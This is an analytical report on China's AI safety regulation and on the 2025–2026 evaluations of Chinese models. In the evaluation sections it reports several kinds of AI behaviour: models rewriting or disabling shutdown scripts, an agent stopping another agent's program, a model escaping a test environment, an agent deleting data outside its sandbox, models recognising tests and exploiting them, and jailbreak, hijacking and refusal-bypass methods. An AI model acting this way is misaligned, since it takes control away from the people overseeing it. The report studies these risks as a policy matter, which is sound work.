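- Defenses fall behind. Security products that rely on fixed rules and samples of known malware may fail against attacks that adapt.
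- Agents attack on their own. An agent with a legitimate goal forms an intention to attack and carries it out, possibly causing widespread incidents without warning.

Refusals and release limits can help with the first, at least for a while. Solving the second requires hospitals, banks and power companies to replace old security systems, so even a perfectly safe Chinese model would not be enough. TC260 adds that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. It names no country, but the concern fits Chinese complaints about Mythos.

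The third problem involves both cyber risk and loss of control. TC260 explains that agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and change files, so a mistake in reasoning can lead directly to an action. It identifies three possible weak points: the limits on the model's behavior, the isolation of the sandbox and real-time monitoring. An engineer can check each of these separately, so this guidance is much more useful than the 2024 edition's, which was mostly about protecting models from hackers.

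Xu Ke, a Tsinghua professor, gave a smaller example at the October conference. Xu's student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside an isolated sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data there. The example shows that telling an agent to stay in a sandbox isn't enough if it still has permission to act outside it, though it doesn't show that the agent wanted to escape.

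#### What it asks of developers

According to 央广网, the third edition puts more emphasis than earlier editions on matching safety measures to the grade of risk. Assessors still start with the three factors from 2025, so the grading remains better suited to ordinary products than to frontier risks.

The new appendix on managing the risks of agents is nine pages long, three times the length of the one on grading. TC260 sorts these risks into four groups: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tools and services, and memory. The groups largely follow the spring technical report on agents. The framework also covers robots, whose errors can injure people and spread through a group of machines in a warehouse or on a production line.

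TC260 separates the duties of model developers, service providers and users. Its guidelines cover research, deployment, daily operation and use. Companies should build safety into a product from design to retirement. For a company that makes agents, this would mean deciding before launch which permissions the agent needs, monitoring how it uses them and having a way to stop it.

None of this is mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee products. That gives a careful company a reason to comply early, but much less reason to a developer that wants to release a strong model quickly and expects no inspection.

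### The security minister and the Party journal

The day before the framework came out, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks in a government outlet. Chen listed six risks and put political security first, which in Chinese politics mainly means protecting the Communist Party's rule. According to The Straits Times, Chen also described two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a potentially serious threat to the computer systems behind China's essential services, and wanted stronger AI security in all areas.

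The essay is a useful check on the more technical documents because Chen's ministry is far more powerful than TC260, and its priorities could shape what a future law requires. But a security minister has an institutional reason to stress foreign threats and political stability, so the essay's order doesn't show how the whole government ranks the risks. Officials worried about American cyberattacks may want stronger Chinese hacking models as well as safer ones.

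In November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published a much more alarming account of loss of control, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds ever better AI, could even threaten human survival. TC260's preface raises a similar worry. A November post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes Matt Sheehan calling the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet.

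An essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before Xi's July speech had taken a different approach. Arcesati interprets it as favoring a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power, which is closer to a concern about people depending too much on machines. The two essays may differ simply because they had different authors, but news that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems came out between the two, which made it easier to argue that loss of control was a present danger.

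The November essay shows that such an argument is now acceptable in a journal that Party officials read. The leadership has not necessarily adopted the argument, as Chen's essay had put political security first only two months earlier.

### Competing drafts of an AI law

In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said at a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. The National Development and Reform Commission went further on November 3, saying China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

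Legal scholars have been preparing for this for years. There are at least three groups with drafts of their own:

- A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model Law in 2023. It proposed a negative list of AI products and services that would need a government permit.
- Scholars led by Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024. It would put additional duties on "critical AI," including foundation models above a certain size.
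- A group at Nanjing University became the third in 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

The first two would regulate frontier models in different ways. A permit lets the government stop a product before launch, but officials have to know in advance which products to put on the permit list. Additional duties for large models would apply automatically, but size is an imperfect guide to danger because smaller models keep improving. Either option could provide a firm legal basis for capability tests, which the filing system does not include.

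These are suggestions from experts. Cheung and Wang stress that the legislature and the State Council did not ask for the Model Law, whose title has always described it as an expert draft. Similar ideas could still appear in an official bill, because legal scholars often advise on legislation in China.

The commission's promise is encouraging but vague. The commission is an economic planning agency and doesn't pass laws, and "AI legislation" could mean more clauses like the one in the Cybersecurity Law. In 2025, AI Safety in China described the government's strategy as adding such clauses to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. A bill on the legislature's schedule that lists what frontier developers must do would be much stronger evidence of change.

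### The Supreme People's Court on liability

Courts already have to decide who pays when AI causes harm. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, a 24-article opinion. According to Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026), the opinion applies existing laws, such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, because China has no dedicated AI law.

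Much of the opinion concerns ordinary disputes. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) lists face-swapping, voice cloning, the digital "resurrection" of dead people, price discrimination and accidents involving self-driving cars. The opinion also covers who has to prove what, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

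The rule on fault is the most important part for frontier risk. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm caused by its product only if the provider is at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI in physical machines such as robots.

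Suppose a company's agent breaks into a hospital's network while carrying out a harmless task. The agent's autonomy would strengthen the hospital's case that the agent's developer should have taken more care. The hospital might cite Framework 3.0 as evidence that the developer should have known about the risk and limited the agent's permissions. A court wouldn't have to accept that argument, but voluntary guidance could plausibly gain legal weight this way.

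At the October conference, Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said that agents can't bear legal responsibility, which falls on the people, organizations and platforms behind them. Yu wants agents to have digital identities so that investigators can trace them.

Tracing an attack is much harder when it involves an open-weight model. If someone downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it for an attack, the victim may never find the attacker. The victim could sue the original developer but would have to show that publishing the weights was careless, and China has no rule yet on when it counts as careless. Liability is also a poor protection against the worst outcomes, because no AI company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, and payment wouldn't undo it.

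### Which of these measures bind anyone

Only the court's opinion and one part of the export regime had immediate legal consequences.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay | Political guidance | No developer directly |
| Framework 3.0 | Published, voluntary | Nobody |
| Registration of certain technology transfers | In force since October 16 | Exporters |
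| New export bans and licenses | Proposed; comments closed on November 15 | Nobody until the ministries issue final rules |
| AI law | Expert drafts and official promises | Nobody |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Issued on September 7 | Courts, and companies that someone sues |

Through the registration rule, officials learn which technologies companies are sending abroad, and the court's opinion gives developers a financial reason to be careful. Neither requires developers to find out, before releasing a model, whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon or whether it resists shutdown.

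The May guidelines on agents come closer. They call on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. But the instruction is general and sets no test that a product must pass. The mandatory standard for agents, which TC260's working group is still drafting, could add one. The standard would apply to agents as products and would not by itself stop a company from publishing the weights of an agent's underlying model.

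## What tests of Chinese models found, 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence on how Chinese models perform in tests of the three risks comes from outside evaluators. CAICT left out most model names when it published its tests of coding models, and Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory included no DeepSeek model in their February report. The most detailed results on named models come from the US government's CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, more recently, Concordia AI and another group in Beijing.

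### How the tests work

A capability test measures the most a model can do. In a typical cyber test, evaluators give an agent a program with a known flaw and see how far it gets toward a working exploit. They often switch off any safeguards that would make it stop, since those could hide what it is able to do. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. Evaluators might give an agent a long task, warn it halfway through that a script is about to shut it down, and check whether it edits the script.

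Evaluators test refusals by first making plain harmful requests. They then repeat the requests with a jailbreak, which disguises a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. The easiest jailbreaks to test are public ones that anyone can copy. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator adjusts the approach after each refusal. This is closer to what a determined criminal would do, and models usually score much worse. Evaluators also test for agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document make an AI agent act against its user.

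Safety test results depend heavily on which safeguards are running. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which the developer trains into the model, from system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, which run alongside it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the system-level safeguards, so the same model can have very different safety scores when tested through the company's own service and as downloaded weights. Both scores are useful, but a comparison between one model's service and another model's downloaded weights is hard to interpret.

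TC260 warned in Framework 3.0 that test results can be unreliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model may behave well during the test and look safer than it is. It may also look less safe than it is if it treats a shutdown scenario as a puzzle and sabotages a script that it would leave alone in a real company. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for references to being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

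### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow instructions from a hijacker. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

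The results had an obvious political use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI," and CAISI counted repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives as a shortcoming alongside the security failures. The difference between 94 and 8 percent seems too large to be explained by the choice of tests, though an agency with this assignment might choose ones that make DeepSeek look bad.

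CAISI published much less about safety in its next two evaluations of Chinese models. In December 2025, it reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, compared with 65.6 percent for GPT-5 and 66.7 percent for Opus 4. Kimi scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but lower on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI also measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found that it did so about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. It published nothing on whether the model would refuse to help a hacker.

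In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained for them. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32 percent of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The evaluation covered only capability and cost.

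The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the most informative of the four on safeguards, because CAISI tested several kinds of misuse separately:

- **Plain cyber requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- **Building exploits.** CAISI gave the model 10 tasks in which it had to develop an exploit as an agent, over up to 300 messages. It never refused.
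- **Sensitive biology.** The model answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software kept improving, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

The first two results are consistent, because GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognize requests that sound criminal, but an exploit task can look like ordinary security work. This is difficult to fix through refusals alone, because professional testers and attackers send much the same requests, and the publisher of an open-weight model can't check who is asking.

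The biology result calls for some caution because CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would count against the model even though it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. This isn't a measured trend, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different company and CAISI had changed its tests. But the result shows that a Chinese open-weight model could resist attacks that had worked easily on DeepSeek's R1-0528.

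### DeepSeek's cyber refusals and the Kimi K3 test

UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The evaluators got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

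Repeating a request works because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model refuses a request 80 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Repetition is also cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

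V4 Pro's low price might appeal to attackers, but its capabilities were limited. On the short tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated corporate network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks. UK AISI doesn't know whether models stall on such networks because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

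The British and American institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model was announced. The assessment used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The second is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, on which a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

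| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The exact ExploitBench scores are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which also gives 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between published scores doesn't mean much.

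K3 was clearly behind, but its one complete attack is still significant. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms and a route its designers had deliberately left open. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports similar results from separate tests. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but had no verified success on the company's harder set of challenges.

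K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The table therefore shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. An attacker might well get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

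The results also came four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights. That left time for a government to act on them, but neither institute has authority over a Chinese company.

### CNAS measures danger in absolute terms

*Red Lines*, by Daniel Remler (CNAS, June 2026), criticizes the habit of asking how far Chinese models trail American ones and favors asking what they can already do. This is a sensible correction, because a hospital whose network is open to attack by K3 is at risk whether or not a better American model exists.

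Remler assesses systems from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He groups the dangers into three domains:

- kinetic, which includes military uses, cyberattacks and biological weapons
- cognitive, which includes censorship, espionage and influence campaigns
- economic and technological, such as other countries' dependence on Chinese systems

He separates dangers that arise when the Chinese state uses AI directly from those that arise when models spread around the world. He concludes that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, which is consistent with the government tests. But the domains he assesses do not obviously cover loss of control, and he thinks the most significant risks come from China's political system. Much of the assessment is therefore about the power of the Chinese state, so a model with excellent safeguards against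 hackers and terrorists would still do badly on it.

Some of the evidence was also old. Remler writes in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, but the number matches CAISI's September 2025 result for R1-0528, and DeepSeek had since released V4.

Remler is more persuasive when he argues that there is too little testing. By June the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, some of them weeks or months after the models were released. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the later test of Kimi K3 each took about a week.

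### Concordia AI's Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeatedly runs the same tests on many models, whereas government evaluators mostly test one new model at a time. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It looked at cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

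In each area, the platform gives a model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Capability benchmarks include hacking puzzles and questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists 31 kinds of jailbreak and how honest it is. The Risk Index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety. If two models have the same Safety Score, the one that is better at fixing laboratory protocols is rated a higher biological risk.

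An index can therefore rise even if no developer has become more careless. Concordia AI found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which is enough to raise their risk. The highest index reached by any model so far can only rise or stay the same. In the year to the first report, it rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

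The results by company are more useful for comparing China with the West:

| Models | Pattern over the year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude | Low risk in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax | Early rise, then a fall, in cyber, biological and chemical risk |
| Tencent's Hunyuan | Steep rise in biological risk |
| xAI's Grok | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |

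The two safest model families, GPT and Claude, were the only ones that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Both are American, but Grok, which is also American, did not consistently score that high. Safeguards in biology were poor across the industry. On one benchmark, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of harmful biology questions, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent.

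Concordia AI's assessment of loss of control was weaker because it relied partly on honesty as an early warning sign. Honesty is a reasonable sign to use, since a model that lies about its abilities is hard to supervise, but an honest model can still resist a shutdown.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and teach the model to refuse them, but an agent's dangerous behavior may appear only after hours of ordinary work, without any harmful request. GLM-5.2's results fit the finding on misuse, because it refused most requests that sounded malicious.

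Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19. On August 12 it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had found increases of 17 to 50 percent. Part of the severalfold rise probably reflects real gains in capability, since UK AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber ability that spring. But any change in the tests or the scale between versions would also affect the index. The rise therefore does not show that an attack had become several times more likely or that safeguards had become worse.

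### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In late November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the most thorough public safety test of a Chinese model so far. It compares the version that DeepSeek launched on August 13 with its April predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The 84-page report covers 36 tests, of which 16 measure capability, 13 propensity and 7 resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

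#### Who paid, and on what terms

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI and paid a fee that the two agreed in advance and that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted them, and says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had agreed beforehand not to do so. DeepSeek did not respond to a newspaper's request for comment.

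These terms protect the findings from direct pressure, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again, and Concordia AI also advises Chinese developers. The results are unflattering enough to suggest that these interests did little to bias them.

The report appeared more than three months after the model, too late to affect the release, which limits the value of the exercise. Tencent, by contrast, had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, help test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan.

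#### What the model could do

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas.

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
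| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but trails the strongest models on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, but sometimes resists shutdown |

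The main misuse concerns were cyberattacks and biology. Le Monde Informatique reports that the model's weakness in hacking was long, complex operations. The tests don't establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon, but a person who can already do most of the work might still benefit from help with one difficult stage.

#### Shutdown scripts

Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent, which would still be a high failure rate for an emergency stop.

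Concordia AI advises interpreting these numbers cautiously. Its audit of the test logs found that the model often identified typical benchmarks as tests, including the one on resistance to shutdown. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower. The model also tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it seldom found a shortcut.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure for a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The group ran 34 evaluations, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another long task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told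 not to interfere.

The fall from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model was mostly trying too hard to finish its task, not pursuing a fixed aim of keeping itself running. This is somewhat reassuring, because an operator can add the instruction. But it is a weak safeguard by itself, since people forget to give instructions and the model ignored one when it needed memory.

These figures don't show that Chinese models resist shutdown more than Western ones. The examples of shutdown resistance in Framework 3.0 came from across the industry, and rates from different tests aren't comparable.

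#### Under attack

Adaptive jailbreaks produced the worst results, lowering safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised safety scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The August version was still much safer than the one from April. Concordia AI rated the August version with guardrails on as at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but did not claim that it was as safe as closed models such as GPT 5.6 Sol.

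Earlier tests of V4 Pro had found similar weaknesses. Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, called the model's safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. Concordia AI worked through an API, so it did not retrain the weights to remove refusals. Someone with a downloaded copy could do that, and would probably get even fewer refusals than the evaluators did.

### Less safety work, or missing guardrails?

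Chinese models may do worse on safety tests because their developers put less work into safety, or because evaluators test them without the guardrails that protect closed Western models. Many of the comparisons don't separate these two causes.

In its biology test of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers the developer had set up. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added safeguards. This fairly represents what a malicious user would face, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai trained its model. CAISI notes that results from Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might differ.

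The V4 Pro assessment is better evidence that guardrails matter, because the model stayed the same while its rate of rewriting shutdown scripts fell from 40 to 12 percent. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also gives some support. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the two Chinese open-weight models, but it also did better than Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. This suggests that the difference isn't entirely due to the models being Chinese, though Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid for the research, and one American open-weight model can't settle the question.

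The 2025 tests suggest that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak more because they lacked safety training than because their weights were open. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100 percent of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, and the American models with 5 to 12 percent. One of the American models tested was gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. If the range includes it, an open-weight model could resist common jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* likewise reports that open and closed models were about equally safe on average, except in biology, where open models did notably worse.

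DeepSeek's progress between April and August 2026 also suggests that some weaknesses in its earlier models were not due to their openness. Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), partly blames American chip controls. Colville argues in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven* that Chinese researchers have too little computing power and put building models ahead of testing them, and that secrecy about their internal tests worsens the problem. This is plausible, but Z.ai faces the same chip controls and still produced a model that was harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

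Too little safety training probably explains most of DeepSeek's very poor results in 2025. It explains less of the difference between Chinese and Western models in 2026, as Chinese models became better at refusing plain requests and familiar jailbreaks. A cleaner test would compare refusals by Chinese and Western models with all system-level safeguards off, and then compare each company's own service. The British and American institutes switched off these safeguards on the American models for Kimi K3's capability tests, but did not publish a matching comparison of refusals.

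UK AISI points out that people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, so open-weight models would be less protected than closed models even if both had the same training.

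## Companies: from the 2024 pledges to DeepSeek's release tiers

The most important safety decision for many Chinese developers is whether to publish a model's weights. They promised in 2024 to manage severe risks, but until autumn 2026 they disclosed very little about how they made that decision.

### Two pledges in 2024

On May 21, 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. The signatories promised to assess severe risks before and during deployment and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

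Zhipu missed that deadline. In December 2025, METR's list of developers with frontier safety policies still included no Chinese company. The closest Zhipu has come is a framework for open-weight models that some of its staff wrote with Concordia AI. It came out in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. The framework is useful, but it commits Zhipu less clearly than the company's own policy would.

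In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the second pledge, a Chinese set of safety commitments drawn up by the industry alliance in which CAICT plays a leading part. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support frontier safety research.

This pledge requires much less than the Seoul one. It sets no thresholds and includes no promise to withhold a model, so a company could test a model, find a serious problem and still release it without breaking the pledge. Outsiders can check the promise about openness but can't easily check most of the others.

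### How much companies publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results:

- 31 releases (3.6 percent) had a published safety result for that specific model
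- 9 of those (1.1 percent) had it at or before launch
- 813 had no safety disclosure at all

That leaves 13 releases for which the company presumably published something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The 1.1 percent matters most for open-weight models, since a test result that comes out after the weights can't affect the decision to publish them. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that 3.6 percent of releases were accompanied by a safety report, but most of the results counted in that figure came out after the release.

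The count covers only what companies disclose, and they may have tested many more models in private. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites a newspaper report that DeepSeek did so, apparently evaluating its systems quietly for frontier risks without revealing the scope or results. The paper adds that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If so, a Chinese company's silence is weaker evidence that it ran no tests than an American company's would be. Still, customers such as hospitals can't use undisclosed tests when choosing a model.

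The count also gives every release equal weight. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, but many were presumably smaller versions or minor updates of the same model, so one good report could cover a whole family. The number of flagship models released with test results would be more informative, as would whether the tests covered weapons and loss of control or only offensive content.

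SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so its figures can't be used to compare them with Western ones. The AI Safety Index allows a limited comparison. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and a panel of experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus.

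These grades suggest that the main gap was between three leading American laboratories and everyone else, since Z.ai and DeepSeek did about as well as Meta and xAI. The graders rely heavily on public documents, which lowers the grades of companies that test privately. They also focus mostly on voluntary measures, while Chinese companies put much of their effort into compulsory filings that they don't publish.

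DeepSeek is secretive about its training data as well as its safety tests. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires the data, although DeepSeek had said in general terms that it uses web pages, e-books and licensed material.

### What companies held back in autumn 2026

In the months around the SemiAnalysis count, several companies began to limit what they released. They did this in quite different ways.

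Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, then carried out security reviews and published the weights in stages, Thorbecke reports. This gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. That benefit ends once the full weights are public, so a staged release works best for flaws that people can fix in a few weeks. The approach was a clear change from June, when Zhipu put GLM-5.2 online with no such delay.

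Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For an open-weight model, this is a better safeguard than training the model to refuse, because training a missing skill back in takes suitable data and expertise. However, it also makes the model less useful to defenders.

MiniMax kept some abilities out of the public version of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters that it unveiled in early December. Its reasons were unusually specific. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the company said that M4 had:

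- broken modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks
- found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code
- combined several flaws to escape from a test environment, gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure

After the last of these, MiniMax strengthened its own systems. It plans to give the restricted abilities to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. The plan resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which left out Chinese defenders and which Chinese commentators had criticized as an exclusive club. MiniMax's plan leaves out foreign defenders. How well the restriction protects the public depends on whether MiniMax removed the abilities or only trained the model not to use them.

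Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed and announced new guardrails for the model. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Hy4. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. AI Safety in China reported on October 15 that ByteDance had set up a safety department. ByteDance's research unit began hiring for a small alignment team the same month.

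Most of these steps are better evidence than a pledge, because they meant losing users, spending staff time or forgoing praise for the model's abilities. However, each company decided about one model at a time and could decide differently about the next. The limits on GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and M4 seem to have been mainly about hacking. No Chinese developer is known to have withheld a model because of what it could do in biology.

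### DeepSeek's rules for releasing a model

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk, its term for frontier risk. The company had been among the strongest supporters of open release. In an earlier document on its training methods, DeepSeek said it published all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets people use them for almost anything. It still intends to publish weights, but no longer promises to do so for every model.

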